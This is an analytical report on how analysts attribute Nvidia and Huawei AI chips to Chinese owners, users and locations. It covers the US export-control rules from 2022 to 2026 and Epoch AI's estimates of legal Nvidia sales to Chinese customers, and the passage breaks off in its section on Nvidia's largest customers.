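# Chinese ownership of AI chips: attributing Nvidia and Huawei accelerators to Chinese customers, and the evidence on export-control leakage

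## The chips, the buyers and the US export rules

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a data-centre processor for training and running AI models. The two most important designers for Chinese buyers are Nvidia, the American company that leads the world market, and Huawei, whose Ascend line is the leading Chinese alternative. Since 2022 the US government has restricted which Nvidia chips may go to China. Judging whether those restrictions have kept computing power from Chinese companies requires knowing how many chips the companies own or use, which no public register records. Analysts instead infer the chips' owner or country from company revenue, chip models, customs records, court cases and press investigations, a process called attribution.

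### From designer to data centre

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and using it means multiplying and adding those numbers many times. Accelerators are chips that run thousands of these operations at once. They are used for training, which sets the weights by passing vast amounts of text or images through the model, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer a question. Both usually take many chips working together, so the speed of a chip's memory and of its links to neighbouring chips matters as well as the speed of its arithmetic. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), the methods page for a sales database from the research group Epoch AI, puts the price of an Nvidia H100 above $20,000.

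Nvidia designs chips, and other companies make them. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea produce the silicon wafers. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply the memory, and contractors such as Hon Hai (Foxconn) and Wistron assemble and test the product. Many of Nvidia's direct customers are middlemen (server makers, system integrators and distributors). They put the chips into servers or pass them on to someone who does, and the servers go to cloud companies and other data-centre operators.

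The company Nvidia invoices is often not the one that will run the chips. In fiscal year 2026, which ended in January 2026, one direct customer accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue and another for 14%. Nvidia is less exact about buyers further down the chain. Many of them buy through several server makers and distributors, and Nvidia only estimates that some account for 10% or more of its revenue each. If it has to estimate the share of its largest end customers, it can hardly vouch for a buyer of a few hundred servers three resales away. Nvidia's engineers do help big cloud companies plan their systems before a sale, so the uncertainty is probably greatest among smaller buyers and resellers, where diversion, the redirecting of chips from their declared buyer or destination, is also easiest to hide.

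Nvidia's accounts also don't show who ends up with its chips. The company sorts revenue by where its customers have their headquarters, but the end customer and the shipping location may be different, according to its note on the method, which edgar.tools' *Segment Information* reproduces. If a Taiwanese manufacturer buys chips, builds servers and sells them to a data centre in Malaysia, Nvidia's accounts show a sale to Taiwan, whoever owns or rents the machines afterwards.

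Huawei's supply chain is shorter at the selling end because the company builds servers around its own chips and runs a cloud business. For manufacturing, it too has depended on foreign suppliers. You et al. note that until the US tightened the relevant controls, Huawei relied on TSMC for the logic dies, the part of the chip that computes, and on imported high-bandwidth memory.

### Ratings and the H100-equivalent

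Eleven chips recur in estimates of China's holdings. Three of them, the A800, H800 and H20, are China-specific chips, which Nvidia made by reducing the performance of existing designs to fit the US limits at the time.

| Chip | What it is | 8-bit operations (trillions per second) | H100e | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Chip-to-chip links (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia, 2020 flagship | 624 | 0.32 | 2.0 | 600 |
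| H100 | Nvidia, 2022 flagship | 1,979 | 1.00 | 3.35 | 900 |
| A800 | A100 for China | 624 | 0.32 | 2.0 | 400 |
| H800 | H100 for China | 1,979 | 1.00 | 3.35 | 400 |
| H20 | Later chip for China | 296 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 900 |
| H200 | H100 with better memory | 1,979 | 1.00 | 4.8 | 900 |
| B200 | Nvidia's next generation | 4,500 | 2.3 | 8.0 | 1,800 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 560–800 | 0.28–0.40 | 1.6 | 392 |
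| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 1,500–1,600 | 0.76–0.81 | 3.2 | 784 |
| Ascend 950PR | Huawei, announced 2025 | 1,000 | 0.51 | 1.6 | 2,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Huawei, announced 2025 | 1,000 | 0.51 | 4.0 | 2,000 |

The Nvidia rows give the company's data-sheet ratings for the server versions of its chips (the 80-gigabyte version, for the A100). These ratings count "dense" operations, which excludes a shortcut for skipping zeros that doubles the advertised figure. The 950 rows give the specifications Huawei announced in September 2025. For the 910B and 910C, the table uses You and colleagues' ranges for operations. A single figure would be misleading, since published 16-bit ratings for variants of the 910B run from 280 to 400 trillion operations a second. No 8-bit rating exists for the 910C, so You and colleagues assume that it would be about twice the 16-bit rating, as it is for the 910B. That assumption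 is why Huawei's newer 950 chips look worse than the 910C in the table.

The H100e column gives each chip's value in H100-equivalents, the common unit in this field. This is the chip's rated dense 8-bit operations per second divided by those of one Nvidia H100, and it lets analysts add up different kinds of chips. An H20 is worth 296 ÷ 1,979, or about 0.15 H100e. If Chinese companies hold H20s worth 220,000 H100e, they therefore hold roughly 220,000 ÷ 0.15, or about 1.5 million chips. Small differences in the ratio matter at this scale. Mobile World Live's *Nvidia to write off $5.5B as US expands chip curbs* cites the analyst Richard Windsor, who put the H20 at 14% of the throughput of Nvidia's high-end chip. At 14%, the same stock comes to nearly 1.6 million chips.

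The unit measures only arithmetic speed, which is a serious flaw when it is applied to the H20. When a model writes text, the chip has to read the weights from memory for every new word or fragment of a word. A model with 70 billion weights at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can read all the weights about 57 times a second, compared with about 48 for an H100. The H20 is therefore nearly a fifth faster than the H100 at generating text for one user at a time, although the unit counts it as only 0.15 of an H100.

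That is the H20's best case. An operator who serves many users together can use each read of the weights for all of them, and arithmetic then becomes the bottleneck again. Arithmetic is also the bottleneck in training and in processing a long prompt before the first word of the answer. An H20 is therefore equivalent to somewhere between 0.15 and 1.2 H100s, depending on the work. Those 1.5 million H20s equal 220,000 H100s by arithmetic speed and about 1.8 million by memory bandwidth, and a more accurate chip count would not close this eightfold gap.

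The same problem affects other rows. An H800 scores the same as an H100 although its links run at less than half the speed, and the H200's extra memory bandwidth doesn't raise its score. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an index of its research, lists an Inference Performance Index from November 2026 that takes in memory and communication between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The H100-equivalent is still the standard unit for counting China's chips, mostly because every chip has an arithmetic rating, or something close to one. It works best as a measure of training capacity.

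### October 2022: arithmetic and links

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces American export controls. It imposed its first AI chip restrictions on Nvidia in August 2022, covering the A100 and H100. On 7 October, BIS issued a general rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), with the stated aim of limiting China's access to advanced computing for military modernisation, including nuclear weapons development, and for intelligence collection and surveillance.

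The rule created a new category of controlled chips, which had to meet thresholds for both computing speed and communication speed. A chip met the first if its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits, came to 4,800 or more. For example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits would qualify, as would 300 trillion at 16 bits. It met the second if it could transfer at least 600 gigabytes a second to and from other chips. Exporters needed a licence to send such a chip to China, and BIS would review most applications under a "presumption of denial", which in practice means refusal. The rule also covered certain foreign-made products derived from American technology or software, in order to reach chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

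Nvidia got round this by slowing the links between chips, as the table shows. The A100 scores 624 × 8 = 4,992, just over the arithmetic threshold, and has a link speed of 600. The A800 has the same arithmetic score but a link speed of 400. The H800 is likewise an H100 with slower links. Both were legal to sell to China, and both matched the original chips in the arithmetic performance that the H100-equivalent measures.

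### October 2023: density, geography and headquarters

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023. The rule renamed the arithmetic score "total processing performance" (TPP) and, as the National Law Review (2023) points out, dropped the link-speed test. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, including the A800 and H800.

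BIS also worried that buyers would order more of a smaller chip, so it added "performance density", the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more. A middle tier below that covers chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters may send chips in this tier to China if they notify BIS beforehand and it raises no objection within 25 days.

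The H20, Nvidia's next chip for China, falls just below these thresholds. Its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, against a threshold of 2,400. Its area of about 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9, against a threshold of 3.2. By these tests it needed neither a licence nor a notification. The rule had no limit on memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could give the H20 faster memory than the H100 has.

The changes in geography matter just as much for attribution. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it was responding to Chinese efforts to get chips through transshipment and diversion, and to use data centres that had them. It extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, though it would presume approval for most of these. It also applied the requirement to firms whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China,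 which face a presumption of denial wherever they want to install the chips. BIS only asked for comments on further regulation of cloud providers, so a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 for a data centre abroad might still rent access to one.

### 2025: the H20 blocked, then licensed

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the much broader AI Diffusion rule, which would have required licences for Nvidia's data-centre chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule, and BIS issued guidance that month on the use of Huawei's Ascend chips.

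The H20 had meanwhile lost its exemption. According to Nvidia's (2025) disclosure to investors, the US government told the company on 9 April 2025 that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China or to companies headquartered there. Five days later, the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two, neither of which TPP measures. The government's stated concern was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nellis and Freifeld, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, reported for Reuters that the restriction also applied to AMD's comparable chip, the MI308.

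According to Fortune (2025), the administration signalled in July, as part of a trade truce with China, that it might allow H20 sales after all. The licence requirement stayed in place, but in August the government began granting licences to sell certain H20 products to certain customers. Officials said they expected the government to receive 15% or more of the revenue from licensed sales. As Nvidia notes, the government never published a regulation to make this binding, and licensed sales were very small.

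### January 2026: the H200, case by case

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25% fee to the US government. This was a far bigger concession than allowing sales of the H20, since the H200 has nearly seven times the arithmetic performance, as the table shows, and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the terms on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies for this review, at about 15,800 and 4,800, but the B200 exceeds both limits, at 36,000 and 8,000.

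An exporter who wants this treatment has to certify a good deal:

- **Volume.** Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what US customers have received for use in the United States since that product's launch, so one chip for China for every two at home. Exports must not delay American orders or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise serve them.
- **Buyers.** The chips must not go to military or intelligence users, or to weapons programmes. The Chinese buyer has to screen its own customers, and the exporter has to give BIS a list of any intended remote users in China and six other countries, or with parent companies there.
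- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with headquarters in the United States must check every shipment on American soil before export, though it may test a sample from each batch.

Read literally, the volume cap rules out sales of a new chip designed only for China, because it limits sales in China to half of those in the United States, and such a chip would have no US sales. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the policy in a BIS press release, saying that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

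The relaxation applies only to exports from the United States to users inside China and Macau. A Chinese company that wants the same H200 for a data centre in Malaysia, for example, still faces a presumption of denial. The rules are therefore stricter on H200s for a Chinese company's data centres abroad than for those in China, which is an odd result for a policy introduced in 2022 to keep computing power away from China.

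The 25% payment is an import tariff, whereas the 15% of the previous summer was a share of Nvidia's revenue from licensed sales and rested on officials' stated expectations. The tariff is not in the BIS rule. JD Supra, which publishes law firms' briefings, describes it as a separate action under Section 232, which allows tariffs on national security grounds. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the export rule.

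The United States can use an import tariff to charge for chip exports because it requires the chips to be tested on its soil first. Nvidia's chips come mostly from Asia, so they must enter the country for testing, and the duty is due on entry. Nvidia expects that it may be unable to pass all of the cost on to its customers.

The US government granted the first H200 licence in February 2026, for small amounts and specific Chinese customers. Nvidia had earned nothing from it by the time of its annual report that month. The company also needed Beijing to let the chips in and did not know whether it would, and the Chinese government had been encouraging companies to buy from domestic suppliers. In November 2026 a further US rule addressed foreign data centres, which the H200 policy had largely left out.

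## Owner, location and user: three ways a chip can be Chinese

"China's AI chips" can mean the chips that Chinese companies own, the chips located in China, or the chips that Chinese companies use. An Ascend chip that a Chinese internet company buys for its own data centre in Inner Mongolia fits all three definitions. But the choice of definition matters a great deal for the chips that the export-control debate is mainly about. It is one reason why estimates of China's computing power can differ widely without any of them being wrong.

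### The three definitions

A chip is Chinese-owned if it belongs to a company based in China. Foreign subsidiaries complicate this definition. The US licence requirement of October 2023 classifies them by their ultimate parent, so a Malaysian data-centre company that belongs to a Beijing group counts as Chinese. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) kept this requirement when it issued guidance in May on which licence requirements it was enforcing.

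A chip is located in China if it is physically there, whoever owns it. Sources differ on whether this includes Hong Kong. US export controls count Hong Kong as part of China, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client briefing from the law firm Morrison Foerster. UN trade data list the two separately, so a chip that goes from Hong Kong to Shenzhen counts as an export, according to *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

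A chip has a Chinese user if a company based in China runs its own work on it, whether the company owns the chip or rents it. If a cloud company rents out a chip, the user is the customer renting it. Use is the hardest of the three to count because a chip can serve several customers in an afternoon and different ones the next month. Analysts can at best estimate how much capacity a company can use.

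The US government wrote a test of this kind into law in November 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million points of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also covers capacity spread over several linked data centres and access through an intermediary. Chips already installed abroad can come under the rule without moving or changing owner if the data centre later rents them to a Chinese company.

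Lawyers disagree about whether the rules already covered use before then. The October 2023 rule covered chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China but didn't say whether renting out their computing power counted. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that supplying computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. In April 2026 Epoch AI still described such rental as generally permitted. BIS now says the 2023 wording covered it all along, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). If BIS is right, some offshore use that analysts had treated as lawful broke the rules.

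A company can use far more computing power than it owns. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 but owned very little of it, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The difference is smaller for Chinese companies but still substantial. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts remote access at about a fifth of China's computing power in November 2026, so adding it to a total that left it out would raise that total by about a quarter.

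A chip inside China can also meet some of these definitions but not others. If a German carmaker rents chips in Shanghai from a Chinese cloud company, the chips are Chinese by owner and location but not by user.

### Companies and the state

Epoch AI labels chips "China" when it infers that they were sold to companies based in the People's Republic of China, but it warns that the label does not mean the Chinese government owns them.

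The dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) classes a system as private if a company owns it and as public if a government body or university does. A mixed class covers systems with both kinds of owner, and private projects that got more than 25% of their funding from a government. This scheme works less well for China than for the United States because, read literally, it classes a state-owned telecoms operator as private.

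Even a perfect record of the chips the state owns would be a poor guide to the chips it can use, because public bodies can rent computing power from private clouds, as Pilz and colleagues point out. A private company could buy H200s legitimately and then rent them to the military, which is why the January 2026 policy includes customer screening.

### Counting by owner

The main dataset on ownership is the AI Chip Owners explorer, which Epoch AI launched in April 2026. Epoch estimates how many chips each designer has sold and divides the total among the largest American cloud companies, the AI developer xAI, Chinese customers and a remainder called "Other". Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) lists Chinese customers as a single group, so the dataset doesn't separate Alibaba's chips from Tencent's.

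Epoch AI applies no strict legal or financial test of "ownership". For example, it credits xAI with a data centre that outside investors partly own. It assigns rented chips to the cloud company that provides them. It doesn't try to establish which country chips are in, although it thinks most chips owned by Chinese companies are probably in China.

Epoch AI identifies Chinese owners largely by chip model. It counts Nvidia's China-specific chips and all of Huawei's Ascend chips as Chinese, along with an estimated share of the A100s that Nvidia sold before the first controls. This is reasonable for models that hardly anyone outside China buys, but it works less well for an H100 that a Chinese group bought through a subsidiary in Singapore, which would probably end up under "Other" even though its owner is Chinese. Licensed H200s could create the same problem on a much larger scale, because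 Nvidia sells the same model worldwide. Analysts will need Nvidia's revenue disclosures, or leaks about individual orders, to tell which H200s went to China.

Smuggled chips have their own category, which is off by default. Epoch believes most of these chips passed through server assemblers or smaller Asian cloud companies, so they are presumably counted under "Other" when the category is off. Epoch doesn't know how much the buyers of smuggled chips overlap with Nvidia's official Chinese customers.

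Timing is a smaller problem. Epoch generally counts a chip when its designer records the sale, which may be when a server maker receives it. The chip may not start running in a data centre until weeks or months later. Epoch doesn't count Nvidia's unsold stock.

### Counting by country

Epoch's AI Chip Imports explorer, launched on 27 October 2026, tracks chips by location. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, it combines customs records with data on domestic production to estimate where the world's AI chips have gone, and it puts about a tenth of the computing power added since 2022 in China, including the chips China makes itself. A count by location can't show who owns or uses the chips. If ByteDance and Microsoft each had a thousand H100s in Malaysia, all two thousand would be counted under Malaysia.

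One weakness of customs records is that chips often cross borders inside other products. AEI calculates that the United States makes about 10% of the world's chips and reports importing another 3%, which together account for only half of the chips it consumes. AI accelerators often travel inside servers, so anyone counting them must also look at trade in servers and judge which servers contain accelerators.

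Two countries can also report the same trade differently. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. An analyst would therefore place more than $3 billion of servers in either China or Malaysia, depending on whose records they used. If smugglers never declare a chip to Chinese customs, trade records still place it in the last country that recorded its arrival.

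### Counting clusters

Pilz and colleagues used company announcements, existing lists of supercomputers and records of notable AI models to compile a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. To qualify, a system had to be on a single campus and, when it began operating, have at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system. Their national totals count systems by location, which they caution doesn't necessarily determine who owns a system or has access to it.

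Unlike sales figures and customs records, this method shows how the chips are grouped. Ten thousand chips on one campus are far more useful for training a large model than the same number scattered over a hundred sites.

The disadvantage is low coverage, which Pilz and colleagues estimate at only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They found about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, and their coverage was probably better for governments than for companies. With so little data, a single new system can change the results. China's share appeared to double between 2019 and early 2022, but the researchers weren't sure whether the rise was real.

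They nevertheless consider the distribution between countries broadly representative, having checked it against other data, and suggest that each country's true capacity is probably 5 to 10 times what they found. They also considered whether Chinese owners had become more secretive, and concluded that this had not affected their coverage. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch's cluster data up to July 2025, treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. This more cautious reading seems wiser, since multiplying every country's total by the same factor only works if Chinese clusters are as easy to find as American ones.

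No comparable dataset covers use by Chinese companies. Epoch's AI Chip Users explorer, from September 2026, covers five developers, all of them American.

### Five hard cases

The table applies the three definitions to chips whose status is unclear or depends on the definition. The last column gives the category each chip would probably fall into under Epoch's method for AI Chip Owners.

| Chip | Chinese owner? | In China? | Chinese user? | Category in AI Chip Owners |
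|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200 in a Hong Kong warehouse | Yes, if a Chinese company has bought it | Yes under US export law, no in a count of the mainland | No, it is idle | China, if Epoch can identify the sale |
| Chip owned by a Singapore company with disputed Chinese backers | Disputed | No, if it is where the company says it is | Depends on the company's customers | Other |
| US cloud company's chip, rented to ByteDance | No | No | Yes | The US cloud company |
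| Ascend chip that Huawei Cloud runs abroad | Yes | No | Only if the customer is Chinese | China |
| Chip smuggled into China and resold there | Yes | Yes | Yes, in most cases | China (smuggled), or Other if that category is off |

The H200 in the warehouse is one of the chips Chinese companies own, but it doesn't yet add to the computing power they can use. Moving it to Shenzhen would take it across a customs border, but US export law already treats the warehouse as part of China.

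People may disagree about the facts of the Singapore company's case and about what would make the company Chinese. The licence requirement depends on where the ultimate parent is headquartered. The November 2026 rule also calls for suppliers and data centres to check whether persons in China directly or indirectly own or control their customers. That check could identify a wealthy individual or a minority shareholder that is not a parent company. The chip's location may also be uncertain. Epoch AI cites an allegation that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered.

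Whether the supplier needs a licence to rent the chip to ByteDance depends on where the data centre is and what the chip is used for. The supplier may need one under the November rule if the data centre is in Indonesia, but not if it is in Virginia, because the rule does not currently cover data centres inside the United States, as ChinaTalk points out. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that picks the next video to show. A supplier could therefore need a licence for ByteDance to train a chatbot but not to rank videos on the same kind of chip.

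Epoch is right to assign an Ascend chip abroad to China if Huawei owns it, even if a Thai bank is its only user. If Huawei had sold the chip to the bank, Epoch's practice of assigning every Ascend chip to Chinese customers would give the wrong answer. An analyst counting chips by the country they are in has to subtract the chip from China's production when it leaves, which is possible only if someone records the export.

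Reselling a smuggled chip within China changes its owner but not the national total. Double counting is a greater risk, because some smuggled servers may already appear in China's import records, as the Malaysian figures suggest. Adding a smuggling estimate to a total based on those records could therefore count the same chips twice.

### Choosing a definition

The right definition depends on what is being measured. ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad make up about a fifth of China's computing power, but about a third of the computing power suitable for training the most advanced models. Leaving them out therefore understates training capacity more than it understates total computing power.

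| Question | Definition to use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Could the Chinese military get access to the chips? | Location, plus use abroad | The Chinese state can reach chips on its own territory whoever owns them, and the military could rent others through intermediaries. |
| How large a model could Chinese companies train? | User | Rented chips count as much as owned ones. Idle chips and small, scattered installations should be left out. |
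| How much do Nvidia and Huawei earn from Chinese customers? | Owner | The buyer pays the chip company, while rent goes to the cloud company. Nvidia also earns money from chips that are later smuggled, but books it under other customers. |
| Did a sale or rental break US export rules? | All three | Location has mattered since 2022 and the owner's headquarters since 2023. The explicit test for remote use dates from November 2026, though BIS says that the 2023 rule already covered it. |

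## Nvidia chips sold legally to Chinese customers

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese customers bought about 400,000 H100e of Nvidia chips through official channels from 2022 to the end of 2025. This is a median, and Nvidia has never published a figure to compare it with. The estimate rests on four premises:

- Nvidia's China-specific chips went to Chinese buyers.
- Nvidia's revenue from China reveals how many A800s and H800s it sold.
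- Chinese customers bought 10–20% of Nvidia's A100s before the 2022 controls.
- The chips that Nvidia credits to its largest known customers did not end up with Chinese companies instead.

The table is a rough reconstruction of the total from the revenue shares and prices that You and colleagues use. The A800 and H800 row is the 400,000 total minus the other two rows.

| Chips | Estimated sales to Chinese customers | Assumed price per chip | Number of chips | H100e |
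|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, in 2022 | $0.9–1.7 billion | $12,200 | 70,000–140,000 | 22,000–44,000 |
| A800 and H800 | $4–6 billion | $12,200 and $29,600 | Depends on the mix | 136,000–158,000 |
| H20 | $18 billion | $11,400–12,200 | 1.5 million | 220,000 |

### The H20: about $18 billion

The H20 accounts for more than half of the computing power, so an error in its sales figure would affect the estimate most. Nvidia has disclosed only part of its H20 sales. According to Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026), it sold $4.6 billion of Hopper data-centre chips to China in the quarter to April 2025. The Hopper generation includes the H100, H200 and H20, but only the H20 was then legal to sell there. For the year before that quarter, You and colleagues assume that the H20 brought in about 13% of Nvidia's $102.3 billion revenue from AI computing hardware, or $13.3 billion. Together, the two periods give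 about $18 billion of H20 sales.

The 13% figure is uncertain because it comes from China's share of all Nvidia's revenue, including graphics cards, but it is reasonably consistent with other evidence. Analysts cited by Reuters estimated that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024, for more than $12 billion. In the April 2025 quarter, H20s made up 48% of Nvidia's $9.7 billion revenue from companies headquartered in China. The same proportion of the previous year's $25.0 billion would be $11.9 billion. The proportion was probably higher in a normal quarter, since the US licence requirement stopped H20 sales on 9 April. If total H20 sales were $16.5 billion instead of $18 billion, Epoch's estimate would fall by less than 20,000 H100e.

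Nvidia sold some H20s to a customer outside China. Epoch puts this sale at about $500 million and treats it as negligible. Fortune (2025) reported a $180 million benefit to Nvidia from such sales in the quarter to July 2025, but that was the accounting gain from releasing a reserve against unsold stock. Nvidia reported the sale itself as about $650 million in its results for the quarter. Even that is only about 57,000 chips, or under 9,000 H100e. Foreign cloud companies would also need China-specific chips for data centres in China, but Epoch knows of no American hyperscaler that has bought them for this purpose.

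H20 sales never recovered after April 2025. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments. In August it estimated it could ship $2–5 billion of H20s the next quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved, Fortune reported. Actual sales were about $50 million, according to Asianet Newsable (2025). VectorShift's summary of the earnings call attributes the missing orders to geopolitics and growing competition in China. By January 2026, licensed H20 sales had reached only about $60 million, according to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*.

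### A100s, A800s and H800s

As far as Epoch knows, Nvidia has not disclosed its A800 or H800 sales, so You and colleagues estimate them from Chinese customers' spending. China accounted for 19% of Nvidia's data-centre sales while the two chips could legally be sold there, and the researchers assume that the AI chips bought with this money were A800s and H800s. Chinese spending on other products would distort this estimate, but A800 sales outside China would not. One such product is the L40, a lesser data-centre chip whose sales the researchers round down to zero.

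Nobody outside Nvidia knows how many of these chips were A800s and how many were H800s. The split affects the number of chips much more than their total computing power. At the prices in the table, $1 billion would buy about 82,000 A800s (26,000 H100e) or 34,000 H800s (34,000 H100e). The same amount spent on H20s would buy only about 12,000 H100e. Nvidia's revenue from China is therefore a poor guide to how fast China's computing power grew, because each dollar bought much less computing power after October 2023.

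The $4–6 billion in the table is between a third and a half of the $12.3 billion that Nvidia earned from Chinese companies in the year to January 2024, according to the segment data on edgar.tools. That share seems plausible, since the $12.3 billion also includes gaming cards and Nvidia's other products. A rough ceiling on the error comes from assuming, implausibly, that Chinese companies spent all $12.3 billion on H800s. They would then have received about 415,000 of them, and Epoch's total would be too low by more than 250,000 H100e.

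The assumption about A100s matters least, because whether Chinese customers bought 10% or 20% of them changes the total by only about 22,000 H100e. Nvidia probably sold around 700,000 A100s in 2022 before the controls took effect, based on three-quarters of its AI hardware revenue for that fiscal year. Epoch starts in 2022, so it leaves out the A100s that Nvidia sold in 2020 and 2021. This omission may matter as much, because many of those chips could still be running and China was a larger part of Nvidia's business then.

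### What the Singapore figures meant

Revenue by country can be an unreliable guide to ownership. Until the middle of 2025, Nvidia assigned revenue to countries by billing address. Singapore accounted for $23.7 billion in the year to January 2025, or 18% of all revenue, and some people suspected that the chips were going on to China. But Nvidia's annual report for that year put shipments to Singapore at less than 2% of revenue. Customers centralized their invoicing in Singapore, and the goods nearly always went elsewhere.

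In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia switched to reporting revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters. Nvidia (2025) said this gave a better picture of where its revenue came from, and it recalculated earlier periods to match. Singapore no longer has its own line. The recalculated figures show only $4.4 billion for all countries other than the United States, Taiwan and China in the year to January 2025, so at least $19 billion of the revenue previously listed under Singapore that year must have come from companies with headquarters elsewhere.

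| Year to January 2025 | By billing address | By headquarters | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3 billion | $77.5 billion | +$16.2 billion |
| Taiwan | $20.6 billion | $23.6 billion | +$3.0 billion |
| China, including Hong Kong | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion | +$7.9 billion |
| Singapore and all other countries | $31.6 billion | $4.4 billion | −$27.2 billion |

Most of the revenue that moved therefore came from American companies. But China's figure also rose by nearly half, which suggests Chinese groups were paying for a good deal of Nvidia hardware through offices abroad. These are net changes, so they don't show how much of the $7.9 billion came from Singapore invoices. They also don't show that anyone broke the rules, because Chinese companies could legally buy H20s and gaming cards through a foreign subsidiary.

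A customer's headquarters is a better guide to chip ownership than its billing address, but middlemen can still obscure who ends up with the chips. A Chinese server maker's purchases count as Chinese even if it sells the finished servers to a European bank, and sales to Taiwanese manufacturers can hide Chinese buyers. Nvidia estimates that American and European end customers accounted for 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese companies in the year to January 2026. The remaining 24% could be worth as much as $10 billion, and Nvidia doesn't break it down by country.

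Nvidia's revenue from customers headquartered in China can be far larger than its sales of AI accelerators to China. In the quarter to April 2026, it earned $4.55 billion from these customers but shipped no Hopper chips to China. In the next quarter, Nvidia (2026) reported $7.88 billion from them, while Hopper shipments to China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion. Assuming that the whole $7.88 billion bought H200s at $27,000 each would give about 290,000 chips, when the real number was below 33,000.

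### China's share of Nvidia's revenue

On a consistent reporting basis, Nvidia's filings show a different pattern from the long decline in China's importance that press accounts often describe. Asianet Newsable, for example, says revenue from China has "steadily collapsed", with its share of Nvidia's total falling from 26% in 2021 to 7.6% in the first nine months of 2025. Its annual figures are for Nvidia's fiscal years, which end in the following January.

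| Nvidia's fiscal period | China revenue and share, as the press reported | China revenue and share, by headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2022 | $7.1 billion (26%) | Not available |
| Year to January 2023 | $5.8 billion (21.5%) | Not available |
| Year to January 2024 | $10.3 billion (17%) | $12.3 billion (20%) |
| Year to January 2025 | $17.1 billion (13%) | $25.0 billion (19%) |
| Nine months to October 2025 | $11.3 billion (7.6%) | $16.6 billion (11%) |
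| Year to January 2026 | Not given | $19.7 billion (9%) |
| Six months to July 2026 | Not given | $12.4 billion (7%) |

The 7.6% figure appears to mix revenue counted by billing address with revenue counted by headquarters. Nvidia originally reported about $5.5 billion and $2.8 billion for the first two quarters by billing address, and $3.0 billion for the third by headquarters. Together these make $11.3 billion. Counting all three quarters by headquarters gives $16.6 billion, or 11% of revenue.

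More importantly, the steady decline between 2023 and 2024 largely disappears when customers are counted by headquarters. China's share was about a fifth in both years, and revenue from Chinese customers doubled in dollars. The big fall came in 2025, when Nvidia lost the H20 business while its sales elsewhere grew very quickly. The 26% share for 2021 may still fairly indicate how much larger China's part in Nvidia's business once was, but no headquarters figure exists for that year, so it is hard to say how much of the later fall is real.

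### Chips credited to the largest customers

Epoch also assumes that Nvidia's largest customers kept the chips that Nvidia credits to them. These are the five American hyperscalers (Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle), the cloud company CoreWeave and xAI. Epoch makes this assumption in its work on smuggled chips, but its division of Nvidia's sales among owners also relies on it.

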